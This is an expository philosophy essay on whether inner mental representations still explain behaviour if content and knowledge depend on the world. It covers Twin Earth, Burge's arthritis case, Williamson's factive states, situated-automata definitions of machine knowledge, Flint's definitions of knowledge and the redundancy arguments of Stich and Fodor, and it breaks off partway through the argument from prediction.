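# Do mental representations still explain anything if knowledge is a relation between subject and world?

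## What representations are and what externalism says

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something, usually something outside, and can be accurate or inaccurate. Psychologists and neuroscientists constantly use such states to explain behaviour. They usually explain how a rat finds its way back to food, or how a pedestrian avoids a cab, by saying that something in the head stands in for the food or the cab, and that the brain uses this stand-in to produce behaviour that suits the real thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Aristotle, who compared perception to wax that takes the shape of a ring but none of its metal.

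Since the 1970s, many philosophers have held that what people think depends partly on their surroundings. What they know also depends on the world, since nobody can know a falsehood. Both ideas raise problems for the view that mental representations explain behavior. If a pedestrian steps back because she knows a cab is coming, and knowing is a relation between her and the street, the state in her head may add nothing to the explanation. And if the meaning of that state depends on things outside her head, it is hard to see how the meaning could cause her to step back.

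### Vehicle and content

A paper map of a town is a physical object with a pattern of ink lines, which philosophers call the vehicle. The content is what a reader would learn from the map if it were accurate, such as that the station lies north of the river. A coffee stain damages the vehicle. If the map shows a bridge in the wrong place, the fault is in the content, and the map misrepresents the town, though it is still a map of that town and no other.

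Vehicle and content can vary separately. A phone's memory or a written list of directions could carry much the same content as the map, and the same pattern of ink could carry different content. Suppose a distant town happened to have an identical street plan, and its own surveyors mapped the town. Their sheet would be a map of their town, even if nobody could tell the two sheets apart.

Possible vehicles in the brain include the firing of single neurons and the activity of populations of neurons. According to the Open Encyclopedia, researchers usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing, and use the word "vehicle" even when they want to leave open whether a state has any content. Any theory of content has to allow for error and for thoughts about things that do not exist, such as tree spirits. It also has to allow a state in the visual system to be about the yellow of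 the cab rather than the previous step in visual processing.

The representational theory of mind applies all this to belief and desire. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known modern form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states as a biconditional. Lightly reworded, it runs:

> X believes that p if and only if, for some inner representation S, X stands in the belief relation to S, and S means that p.

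Here S is the vehicle and p gives its content. A person stands in the belief relation to S when S serves as a premise in their reasoning and combines with their desires to produce action. Philosophers often describe this as having S in the "belief box". If a representation with the same content is in the "desire box", the person wants p to be so. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, believing that Elvis is dead, fearing it and regretting it are different relations to one representation. S is a repeatable type, like a word, and each occurrence of it in a brain is a token. On this theory, thinking is a chain of tokens in which earlier ones cause later ones. For example, a token meaning that whales are mammals and another meaning that Moby Dick is a whale together cause a third, meaning that Moby Dick is a mammal.

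The theory can't apply to every belief. Most people believe, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but almost none of them have ever had a mental token with that content. Fodor therefore limited the theory to cases where the belief operates as a cause. Daniel Dennett raised a harder case, in which the designer of one chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description is useful, since an opponent can count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program has that content. The standard reply is that the program represents board positions, and its habit with the queen comes from the rules it applies to those representations, not from a represented instruction that it consults. This reply saves the theory as Fodor stated it, but accepting it means conceding that some true and useful descriptions of what an agent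 believes have no corresponding representation in the agent.

Fodor's label, "representational theory of mind", can mislead because some writers use it for the looser view that mental representations exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recommend the looser use, since someone may think that vision uses representations while denying that beliefs are relations to them.

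### Twin Earth and arthritis

The biconditional does not specify what gives S its content. Two thought experiments persuaded many philosophers that what is inside the person's head does not fully determine it.

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*, imagined a planet called Twin Earth that matches Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rain is not H2O but a different compound, abbreviated XYZ, which looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, nobody on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth, and his double on Twin Earth shares his feelings and his interior monologue. Even so, Putnam argued, Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and his double's word applies to XYZ. People use "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them that they have been calling "water", and it takes chemistry to find out what counts as the same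 liquid. An Earthling in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken, though it took later science to show this.

Putnam was arguing about words. In his story the twins are psychological duplicates, as Pitt (2020), in *Notes to Mental Representation*, points out. Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge carried the argument over to thoughts. If Oscar says "water is wet" and means it, the sentence gives the content of his belief, so a difference in what the sentence is about is a difference in what he believes. His double has never come across H2O and has no beliefs about it. (Human bodies are largely water, so the two could not really be exact duplicates. Putnam's other cases avoid the snag: he also imagined aluminium and molybdenum trading places, and elms and beeches, which he confessed he could not tell apart.)

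In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) reached a similar conclusion using a difference in language rather than chemistry. A man has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh, until his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. Now imagine the same man, with the same bodily history, hearing and uttering the same sounds, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of rheumatoid ailments. No word he knows there means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Burge concluded that in this community the man does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true, even though everything inside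 him is the same and only other people's use of the word is different.

Content externalism is the view these cases support: what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. It does not put thoughts outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* borrows a comparison from Donald Davidson to make the point. A patch of red skin is sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sunburn is on the skin. A vehicle can likewise sit entirely in the brain while its content depends on lakes or dictionaries. (Some philosophers hold that vehicles themselves can lie partly outside the body, in a notebook for instance, but that is a separate thesis.)

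Not everyone accepts the verdicts. Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal, among others, reply to Burge that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in a thigh never had the ordinary concept. He has the same looser concept in both communities, so his thoughts do not differ. Segal also points to concepts such as phlogiston, which people reasoned with although nothing in the world corresponded to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* adds that experimental philosophers who tested thought experiments of this kind found differing intuitions, which is a problem for arguments that rely heavily on intuition. Externalism is still the more popular position, and the worry about inner representations arises even if externalism holds for only some thoughts.

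### Wide and narrow content

An exact duplicate of a penny in somebody's pocket must have the same shape, because shape depends on the penny alone, but it need not be in a pocket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses this contrast to define two kinds of content. Any exact duplicate of a thinker would share the thinker's narrow content. Wide content also depends on the thinker's surroundings, so duplicates can differ in it. If Putnam and Burge are right, the contents people ordinarily report, such as that water is wet, are wide.

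Oscar and his double plainly have something in common, since each reaches for a glass when thirsty, but it is less clear whether they share any narrow content. One suggestion is that both believe that the clear, drinkable liquid around here is wet. But "liquid" may be open to a Twin Earth story too, and Burge thought his argument also covered words for observable qualities. Fodor proposed something more abstract, that narrow content is a function from settings to wide contents. Given Earth, the function yields the content that water is wet, and given Twin Earth, it yields a content about XYZ. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function is neither true nor false until someone supplies a setting, so it is doubtful that it counts as content. The objection has force, because a state that represents nothing about the world until it has a location looks more like a vehicle with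 a use than like a belief.

### Why knowing goes further

Some states of mind depend on the world more directly. A person can believe, hope or fear that it is raining when the sky is clear, but she cannot know that it is raining unless it is. Philosophers call states like knowing factive. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, also lists perceiving, remembering and regretting that something is so. He describes a well-informed citizen who has not yet heard that Lincoln has been shot dead at the theatre. The citizen still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President, but he no longer knows it, and he has no way of telling that anything has changed.

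Content externalism makes the world matter to the biconditional's clause "S means that p". With knowing, the world also matters to the person's relation to that content. Oscar and a neighbour could share a belief with the same wide content, and one might know it while the other merely believed it. Almost everyone agrees that knowledge requires truth, but Williamson's view that knowing is a state of mind in its own right is much more contentious.

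In *The Cost of Treating Knowledge as a Mental State*, Smith measures how large a step that would be. For each kind of externalism, he asks how a person's mental state could change without any relevant change inside the person. He then compares how fast the change would happen, how far away the trigger could be, and how often it would occur.

| What depends on the world | Smith's example | Speed | Trigger | Frequency |
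|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of beliefs about natural kinds | A traveller moves unknowingly to Twin Earth, and his "water" beliefs come to concern XYZ | Slow | In causal contact | Rare |
| Content that rests on other people's usage | An American settles in Britain, where "chicory" names a different plant | Slow | In causal contact | Common |
| Content of "that apple" thoughts | Someone swaps the apple for a lookalike | Fast | In causal contact | Rare |
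| Seeing, as opposed to seeming to see | A perfect hologram replaces a blue cube | Fast | In causal contact | Rare |
| Knowing, if it is a mental state | A painter turns a blue shopfront red while a customer is abroad | Fast | At any distance | Common |

The customer stops knowing that the shopfront is blue when it is repainted, even though she is thousands of miles away. In Smith's most extreme case, a man adrift in a space probe billions of miles from Earth shaves his head. His friends on Earth stop knowing that he has a full head of hair hours before light from the probe could reach them. Smith considers this a drawback of Williamson's view but does not claim to have refuted it. The cases show that accepting Putnam and Burge is not enough to justify the stronger claim. They also raise an obvious difficulty about explanation, because the customer abroad behaves exactly as she did before.

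### Three questions about explanation

Here, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor, with everything else held fixed, would change the outcome. Suppose a walker turns left at the church because her map shows the street bending left. She would turn right if the map showed it bending right, but a different cover on the map would not change her route. The test gives a definite answer only if we specify what is held fixed and how to describe the outcome, and many disagreements about representation are about one of those two things.

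Twin Earth lets us test whether content explains behaviour, because it changes a state's content while leaving its vehicle alone. Oscar and his double reach for their glasses with the same arm movement, so the change in content makes no difference to the movement. Their behaviour does differ if it is described as drinking water, since only Oscar does that. But the liquid in the glass could account for this difference. If Oscar were handed a glass of XYZ, he would drink XYZ, whatever his thoughts were about. Fodor responded to this kind of problem by looking for narrow content that could explain behaviour, and Stephen Stich by proposing a scientific psychology without content. Defenders of wide content can reply that people properly say a mosquito bite caused a swelling, although what makes a mark a mosquito bite is where it came from. But whatever the mosquito left in the skin seems to explain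 the swelling by itself.

Once we know how a person is related to the world, does the vehicle, meaning the way her brain stores what she knows, explain anything more? To examine this, we can keep what she knows fixed and vary the vehicle. Suppose two people both know the way to the station, one from a memorised list of turns and the other from something like an inner map. They normally walk the same route, but if a street is closed, perhaps only the second finds a way round. The vehicle seems to make that difference. Someone who thinks vehicles are redundant will answer that the second walker knew more about the town. The dispute is then over whether every such difference can be redescribed as a difference in knowledge.

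**Do vehicles have content at all?** This question is about what exists, and it would arise even if nobody cared about explaining behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia divides it further into what makes a state a representation and what fixes its particular content. A forester can learn a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree uses the rings that way. If brain states had content only in that sense, for the scientists who study them, the states could still be real and still drive behaviour.

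If vehicles have no content, content explains nothing. The converse does not follow, because a state might have a definite content that makes no difference to what anybody does. In *What Is a Theory of Mental Representation?*, Stich makes a related distinction between two claims within eliminativism, the rejection of such states. The weaker is that beliefs and desires will play no role in a mature theory of what causes behaviour. The stronger is that beliefs and desires do not exist. An argument for the weaker claim needs further premises to support the stronger one.

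## Knowledge defined as a relation to the world

When her local shopfront changed colour, the customer lost a piece of knowledge, though nothing in her had changed. Two very different lines of work accept results like this. Williamson treats knowing as a basic state of mind that a person can be in only if the world is a certain way. Computer scientists in the 1980s defined what a machine knows by how its internal state correlates with the state of its surroundings. Neither account mentions inner sentences or maps, so each lets us describe what a person or machine knows without describing how they represent it.

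### Knowing without a recipe

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers hoped to define knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose a man sees a clock that shows three and correctly believes it is three, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. He has good reason for his belief, yet he doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier published cases with this pattern in 1963. Other philosophers added conditions to rule them out, and new counterexamples followed.

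Williamson concludes that knowledge cannot be analysed as true belief plus some further condition. Knowledge requires truth, but it does not follow that such an analysis exists. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can name an independent condition that, added to being coloured, makes something red. The only candidates, such as "red if coloured", already mention red.

He also argues that if the concept of knowing is purely mental, no analysis of it that includes "true" can be correct, because a compound concept is purely mental only when all its parts are, and the concept of truth makes no reference to anyone's mind. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that knowing is purely mental. Smith adds that a philosopher can deny that knowledge is a mental state and still doubt that anyone will analyse it. The many failed definitions are therefore better evidence that knowledge cannot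 be analysed than that it is a mental state.

Williamson describes how knowing relates to other attitudes instead of breaking it into components. Some attitudes are factive, meaning that people can have them only to truths. Some factive attitudes are processes, such as forgetting, and others are states, such as seeing or remembering that something is so. He proposes that knowing is the most general factive state, the one a person is in if she is in any of them. He compares it to being coloured: anything coloured has some particular colour, and anyone who knows that it is raining knows it in some particular way, perhaps by seeing or hearing it, even if the language has no word for that way.

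True belief is an awkward case because, like knowledge, it requires that what is believed be true. If believing truly were one of the states that Williamson takes to imply knowledge, every lucky guesser with a true belief would have knowledge. He excludes it by counting only attitudes whose verbs cannot be defined from simpler parts. He also argues that believing truly is not a mental state, although it lies between two states that are, since everyone who knows believes truly and everyone who believes truly believes. A geometrical example shows that this is possible. Every equilateral triangle has sides that look equal to the naked eye, and every triangle whose sides look equal is a triangle. Being equilateral and being a triangle are geometrical properties, but having sides that look equal depends on human eyesight. The rule about verbs, however, assumes that "know" has no definition. The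 account describes what knowing is if it can't be analysed, and the case for that still rests largely on the failure of attempts to analyse it since 1963.

Some philosophers object that a person can see that something is so without knowing it. For example, a woman looking at real rain may have strong evidence that she is hallucinating, and so stop believing that it is raining. Williamson replies that she sees a situation in which it is raining but does not see *that* it is raining. Similarly, someone who has never heard of chess can watch Olga play chess without seeing that she is playing chess. The reply is consistent, but the claim that "seeing that" always brings knowledge is less interesting if "seeing that" is so demanding.

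Williamson also explains belief in terms of knowledge, reversing the usual order. Roughly, to believe something is to treat it as if one knew it, above all by relying on it when deciding what to do. The citizen who hasn't heard the news about Lincoln still treats "Lincoln is President" just as he did when he knew it. On this view, factive states matter to people because they involve a match between mind and world, but Williamson leaves open what that match consists of. The computer scientists proposed a precise account of it for subjects far simpler than people.

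### A pump with one bit of memory

In early artificial intelligence, researchers usually held that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing that fact in some formal language, or can derive one from the sentences it stores. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, set an alternative against this view, which he called situated automata. A robot that has to react at once often cannot afford to derive facts from a database and keep the database up to date. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, defined knowledge instead by the correlation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, state the definition for systems with any number of components. For a single machine it comes to this:

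> A machine in internal state s knows that p if and only if p is true in every possible state of the world in which the machine is in s.

An example is a cellar pump whose control circuit has one bit of memory. The cellar is either wet or dry, and its lamp is either on or off. A sensor a little above the floor sets the bit to 1 only when the cellar is wet. Shallow water may not reach the sensor, so the bit can be 0 even when the cellar is wet. There are eight combinations of water, lamp and bit, and the wiring rules out the two in which the bit is 1 and the cellar is dry.

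When the bit is 1, two possibilities remain: a wet cellar with the lamp on and a wet cellar with the lamp off. The pump knows that the cellar is wet, because that is true in both, but it doesn't know whether the lamp is on. When the bit is 0, all four combinations of water and lamp are possible, so the pump doesn't know whether the cellar is wet either. The circuit contains no sentence about water and does no reasoning.

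If the sensor wire is now cut so that the bit sticks at 1, the circuit is in the same state as before, and the cellar may still be wet. But the bit can now be 1 in a dry cellar, so the pump no longer knows that the cellar is wet. The pump behaves as it would with the wire intact until the water drops below the sensor. An intact pump would then stop, but this one keeps running.

This verdict depends on which states count as possible. An engineer who worries about broken wires could count a dry cellar with a cut wire and the bit at 1 as a possible state. Then even a pump with an intact wire would not know that the cellar was wet. So the definition yields knowledge only relative to somebody's assumptions about what is possible.

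Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990) make this background explicit in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*. A programmer describes the environment and the conditions that the machine should track, and a compiler turns the description into a circuit. At each clock tick, the circuit uses its old state and new input to move to the state that best captures what must now be true. The compiler does all the logical inference before the machine runs. Rosenschein proves that the machine's states will match the world at every tick, provided that the description of the world is accurate and the input signals are reliable. Cutting the wire makes the signals unreliable, so the guarantee no longer holds.

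### What follows from sharing an internal state

Having the same internal state is what mathematicians call an equivalence relation, like having the same birthday. Every state of the world has the same internal state as itself. If one has the same internal state as another, the reverse is also true. And if a first matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. A relation like this sorts all the possible states of the world into groups that do not overlap. The pump has two groups, one for each value of the bit. A machine knows p if p is true throughout the group that contains the actual state of the world, and several properties follow:

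- Whatever the machine knows is true, because the actual state belongs to its own group.
- If the machine knows p, and p entails q, then it knows q. Wherever p is true q is true, so q is true throughout the group as well.
- If the machine knows p, it knows that it knows p. Every member of the group has the same group around it, so if "the machine knows p" is true at one member, it is true at all of them.
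- If the machine does not know p, it knows that it doesn't. If p is false somewhere in the group, then "the machine does not know p" is true at every member.

Logicians call the system with these properties S5. Fagin and colleagues point out that S5 does not determine which states of knowledge a given system can reach. They imagine two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice doesn't know whether it is raining, but she knows that either it is raining and Bob knows it, or it is dry and Bob doesn't know that it is dry. S5 allows this. But suppose the robots first observe the weather, then only exchange honest messages, and never forget anything. If it were dry, Bob could tell Alice that he doesn't know that it is raining, and she could work out that it was dry. The two would have learned about the weather just by talking, though neither had any information about it to begin with. That is impossible, so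 it must be raining. The same reasoning applies wherever Alice has the same information, so she knows that it is raining after all.

Suppose two robots, Alice and Bob, are connected by a line that may not work, and Alice sends "Hello". If the line works, Bob receives the message and knows that it works. If it doesn't, he can't tell whether the line is broken or Alice sent nothing. Alice knows all this but doesn't know whether the line works, so she doesn't know whether Bob knows that it works. What a machine can know therefore depends on how the whole system runs, including what its parts can observe and whether the environment can interfere with their messages.

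### Knowing too much

The second property in the list causes the most trouble. Mathematical truths hold in every possible state, so by this definition the pump knows that there are infinitely many primes, whether its bit is 0 or 1.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling regard this closure under entailment as an advantage. One of their examples is a memory location that stores a lower bound on Fred's age. If the location holds 20, it carries the information that Fred is at least 20, that he is at least 19, that he is old enough to vote, and infinitely many other things. The machine does not have to store these consequences separately, so they take up no extra memory.

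The result is plainly wrong for people. In a reply to *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint, 2021), a commenter called duck_master recalled having no idea one morning what 384,384 times 20,201 was, then using a calculator and knowing the answer, 7,764,941,184. On the relational definition, duck_master learned nothing about multiplication from the calculator, because the product is the same in every possible state of the world. But something clearly changed, since duck_master could now answer the question.

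Fagin and colleagues describe their notion of knowledge as an external one, meant for a designer reasoning about a system, and they say outright that a component cannot answer questions based on what it knows in this sense. Closure is therefore harmless for the designer's purposes, and we can't assume a machine will act on something just because it knows it.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's own theory shows part of what is missing when knowledge is defined as a relation to the world. They define a translation between two memory locations that encode information differently. It takes what the first location's value implies about the world and finds the value of the second that best captures it. They note that the amount of computation required depends heavily on the two encodings, not only on which facts they carry. For example, if one location holds the product of two large primes and another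 is supposed to hold the primes, the first already carries all the information the second needs, but computing the second's value may take a very long time. Two machines can therefore know exactly the same things by this definition but differ greatly in how soon they can act on them.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Williamson accepts that what people know is true but rejects both introspection properties. The citizen who hasn't heard about Lincoln is a counterexample to the second, since he no longer knows who is President and has no way to know that he doesn't.

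The case against the first is subtler. In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) describes someone with normal eyesight looking at an unmarked clock face. Suppose the hand points to 3:10, and her eyes let her place it to within five minutes either way. She knows that it is somewhere from 3:05 to 3:15. But for all she knows, it is at 3:12. If it were, the most she could know is that it was somewhere from 3:07 to 3:17, so she would not know that it was somewhere from 3:05 to 3:15. She knows this only if the hand is exactly at 3:10, which, in whole minutes, is one of eleven positions she can't rule out. If all eleven are equally likely, the probability on her evidence that she doesn't know it is about 91%, even though she does. Dividing the dial more finely brings that probability as close to 100% as one likes.

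The woman's inability to tell positions apart is not an equivalence relation. She can't tell 3:10 from 3:15, or 3:15 from 3:20, but she can tell 3:10 from 3:20, so the positions do not sort into separate groups. The pump avoids this problem because the definition gives every machine perfect knowledge of its own internal state. "The bit is 1" is true in every state of the world in which the bit is 1. A defender of the formal account could treat the woman the same way by including her exact visual state in each possibility, but she would then have to count as knowing that state. Williamson gives reasons to doubt that people have such access to themselves. A man may sincerely think he doesn't care who wins a match, then discover from his disappointment that he had been hoping for the other result.

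Williamson accepts the computer scientists' assumption of perfect introspection as a simplification. Someone who studies how information spreads between agents may reasonably ignore what each agent doesn't know about itself. But he objects that many people who use these models have come to treat the assumption as a truth about knowledge.

Dropping the groups also allows an undeceived person to know more than a deceived one. In Williamson's models, a deceived person can be unable to rule out that the situation is normal, while an undeceived person's knowledge rules out the deception. An engineer could then include broken wires among the possibilities without taking knowledge away from a pump whose wire is sound. (Williamson is unlikely to credit a pump with knowledge, since on his account a knower has to grasp the proposition.) But the pump's internal state would no longer determine which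 possibilities are open, so the model would have to specify them some other way. The formal definition derives knowledge from the correlation, whereas Williamson assumes that knowledge exists and uses his models to describe its structure.

### When the correlation is imperfect

Real sensors make mistakes. If the bit is 1 and the cellar is dry in even one possible state, the strict definition implies that the pump never knows the cellar is wet. Rosenschein worked with Michal Irani, a visiting student, on a version that requires only that p be probable, given the machine's internal state.

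Probabilities are harder to combine than certainties. In the strict theory, if one memory location carries the information that p and another carries the information that q, the pair carries both, so engineers can design components separately and join them. But suppose a float switch reads "wet" on 100 occasions and the cellar is wet on 96 of them. On five of the 100, a second gauge reads "dry", and on four of those five the cellar is dry. Given the float switch alone, the cellar is 96% likely to be wet. Given both readings, it is 20% likely to be wet. Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state limits within which a probability will stay when only part of the machine's state is given. Engineers can then build from components again, but the designer has more to get right.

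The change also affects the list of properties. A machine "probably knows" p if p is at least 95% likely given its internal state. It still probably knows whatever p entails, since the consequences of p are at least as likely as p. It also keeps perfect introspection, because the probability depends only on the internal state. But it can probably know something false, and it can probably know two things without probably knowing both together. For example, two independent facts that are each 96% likely are only about 92% likely to both be true. A designer could add a requirement that p be true. Knowledge would then require p to be likely and true, but not believed, and the man with the stopped clock shows why that isn't enough, since his clock had been reliable but was right by luck.

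### Rocks, recorders and a sinking ship

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, wanted a definition of this sort so that he could look inside a machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, and find out whether it had been building up knowledge of its owners' psychology. He did not want to have to trust the machine's answers. He asked what it means physically for knowledge to accumulate in a region of space, without assuming which things are agents or computers. In 2021, he tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

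Flint first proposed that a region gains knowledge as it comes to look more like its surroundings. But a map in a computer's memory looks nothing like the coast, so he tried mutual information, which measures how much learning the state of one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This fails too, because light reflected from the Earth leaves tiny traces in a rock in orbit, giving the rock enormous mutual information with human affairs. The rock is just as much a problem for the situated-automata definition, which implies that if the exact arrangement of its electrons could not have come about unless certain people did certain things, then the rock knows that they did them.

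Duck_master accepted this conclusion, holding that the rock knows about human affairs when described down to its particles but not when described by its visible shape and cracks. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master replied that a thing still lacks knowledge of any fact to which it has no relation. Rosenschein and Kaelbling could answer similarly, since their theory begins with a designer who picks out the machine's memory locations and the values they can take. That is easy for a pump, but Flint wanted a test that would work when nobody has designed the system's internal states or knows where to look. An answer that begins with a choice of description doesn't provide one.

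Chris_Leong, also replying to Flint, argued that a collection of particles represents something only within an interpretative frame, and suggested looking for the simplest frame that works. Flint agreed that knowledge may be relative to a goal, but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form any intelligent species could decode.

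Flint's third definition counted only information in a digital layer, such as the ones and zeros of a computer, whose changes can be predicted without knowing the physics underneath. This solves the problem of the rock, but it counts a camera that records everything as more knowledgeable than a person who forgets the details and keeps a useful model. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) based the fourth definition on behaviour. Suppose a go-kart's computer sees a right-hand bend coming and prepares for it. At the last moment, we freeze the world and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The kart takes the new bend worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, and the size of this loss measures how much it knew. A cruder kart, which drives straight until it bumps into a wall and then corrects itself, loses no performance. Adding a hard drive that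 stores all its sensor data doesn't change the result, so the recordings don't count as knowledge under this test.

The relational definition handles the recorder better than Flint's treatment of information suggests, if we apply it to parts of the kart. The hard drive carries information about the bend, but the steering circuit doesn't, because its state depends only on bumps. The kart as a whole knows about the bend even though the circuit that turns its wheels doesn't.

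Flint's counterexample to his own fourth definition is a ship that charts a coastline and sinks before anyone uses the chart. Nothing the crew did depended on the chart, so by the definition's behavioural test they had learned nothing from making it. A commenter called Pattern didn't think this was much of a problem, since the ship had acquired information and then lost it. Flint replied that he would worry about a vacuum cleaner with a detailed model of human psychology even if it never used the model. Charlie Steiner suggested that people call the chart knowledge because they expect sailors who can read charts to be around.

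John Wentworth's reply is the most useful, because it shifts the question from what an agent does to what it can do. An agent with no information to distinguish two situations must act the same way in both. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart must treat them alike, but a note whose text depends on the kind of iron lets him treat them differently if he can respond to the text. The sunken chart then counts as knowledge, because the crew could have steered by it, and the rock does not, because nothing in it could use the traces in its electrons. But to decide what a crew or a circuit could do with an inner state, we need to know which other parts can read it and how much work that takes. Two machines whose states correlate with the world in exactly the same way can differ in both respects.

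## The arguments that representations or their contents are redundant

A redundancy argument is an argument that one factor explains nothing more once another is in place. Such arguments can be made against both knowledge and inner states. A pump whose bit has stuck at 1 runs just as it would if it knew that the cellar was wet, so once we know its inner state, its knowledge seems to add nothing to the explanation of why it runs. But anyone who knows that a woman knows the way to the station and wants to catch a train can predict her route without knowing how her brain stores it, so in her case the inner state seems to add nothing.

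### The argument from duplicates

The argument against knowledge and content has five steps:

1. The causes of a movement are local. What moves a person's arm now is the present physical state of her body.
2. So two people who are physically alike inside, and who receive the same stimuli, move in the same way.
3. Psychology should therefore explain behaviour only by properties that such duplicates must share.
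4. Duplicates can differ in what they know and in the wide content of their thoughts.
5. So neither knowledge nor wide content belongs in a psychological explanation.

Stich (1978), in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, called the third step the principle of psychological autonomy. According to the principle, the properties that explain behaviour supervene on an organism's current, internal, physical properties, meaning that organisms cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. The word "current" excludes history, so it can make no difference whether someone really remembers the Watergate hearings or only seems to. The word "internal" excludes the surroundings, and therefore knowledge.

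In Stich's example, Jones knows that there is no greatest prime number and writes this in an exam. If the person who told him had only been guessing, Jones would have believed this without knowing it, and he would have written the same answer. Stich concluded that "what knowledge adds to belief is psychologically irrelevant." He took knowledge to be belief plus something non-psychological. Williamson rejects that analysis, but the example doesn't depend on it. It only requires that Jones could have the belief and write the same answer without the knowledge. The example has a more serious limit, because writing one answer is a very short piece of behaviour and Williamson's case for knowledge depends on longer ones.

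Stich's main target was belief. He assumed that if your belief is true and mine is false, they are different beliefs, and he then described duplicates whose beliefs differ in truth. Stich believes that he has tasted a bottle of Château d'Yquem 1962. A replica of him made a moment ago believes the same of himself, but falsely, because he has never tasted wine. Similarly, if somebody froze Stich this afternoon, stored him in Iceland and thawed him out a century or two later, he would still believe that there were strawberry farms nearby, but that belief would be false. In each pair the inner state is the same but, on Stich's assumption, the beliefs differ, so under the autonomy principle the belief can't explain anything.

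In an appendix, Stich conceded that common sense does not always support the assumption. If Jones and Smith each believe that he himself will win the next presidential election, people will readily say either that they share one belief or that they hold two different ones. Stich therefore limited his conclusion to theories that treat believing as a relation to something abstract, such as a proposition, that represents the world as being a certain way. His conclusion also allows that explanations in terms of content could be true. As Wallis (1990) puts it in *Stich, Content, Prediction, and Explanation in Cognitive Science*, such explanations, so far as they are possible at all, fall outside cognitive science.

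Stich (2011) recalled in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay first published in 1991, that he had thought the autonomy principle obvious and had offered little support for it. Carruthers and George Botterill defend it more fully in their chapter *Content for psychology*. They hold that sciences, except historical ones like geology, classify things by their causal powers, meaning what the things would bring about in various circumstances. Duplicates have the same causal powers, since Oscar would do on Twin Earth whatever his double does there. If a man trips over a chair in the dark and breaks his leg, the chair's mass, shape and rigidity explain the break. The object counts as a chair because somebody made it for sitting on, but that did not contribute to the break.

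Botterill and Carruthers accept that some relational properties have effects. Being a planet, for example, means standing in a certain relation to a sun, and gravity makes that relation affect how the planet moves. But they find nothing comparable to gravity that links a thought about water to the chemistry of the water in lakes.

Fodor reached a similar conclusion from the idea that thinking is computation. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*, he argued that a computer processes symbols according to something like their shape, so what they refer to and whether they are true can't affect the processing. He called this the formality condition. His example was Terry Winograd's program for moving toy blocks, which reported where the blocks were, recalled where they had been and planned how to rearrange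 them. The blocks didn't exist, but Winograd had arranged the program's memory as if they did, so it worked just as well even though all its "beliefs" were false. Fodor described it as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Since knowing requires truth, and a symbol's shape doesn't determine whether it is true, he concluded that there can be no psychology of knowledge.

Unlike Stich, Fodor wanted to keep content. He suggested that thoughts that differ in content usually differ in form as well, so content can affect behaviour through form. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, but he did not represent her as his mother. If he had, he would have had a different symbol in his head and would have acted differently. The suggestion fails for Oscar and his double, whose thoughts differ in content but not in form, which is why Fodor looked for narrow content.

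Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument applies more broadly. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kim, Jaegwon (1934–)*, it starts from the physicalist view that every physical event has a complete physical cause. Kim adds the principle, discussed in the essay *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, that one event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. If nerve signals completely explain why an arm rises, an explanation that cites the person's reasons must either depend on the neural explanation or be rejected. Narrow content might pass this test because it supervenes on the state of the brain. It is harder to see how wide content, which does not supervene on the brain, could depend on the nerves in the right way.

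But the same reasoning would also count against genes and water molecules as causes, since subatomic processes realise everything they do. Botterill and Carruthers reply that few people think the only real causes are subatomic, and that reasons are causes if they figure in laws of their own, such as the law that people try to get what they want. That answers Kim if there are such laws. It doesn't answer Stich's objection to wide content, which concerns where a property's basis lies, not how high-level the property is.

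### The argument from prediction

The opposing argument leaves the vehicle with nothing to do:

1. If an agent knows that an action will get it what it wants, then, other things being equal, it takes that action.
2. So what an agent knows and wants is enough to predict what it does.
3. So agents who know and want the same things do the same things, however each of them stores what it knows.
4. So the inner symbols add nothing to the explanation.

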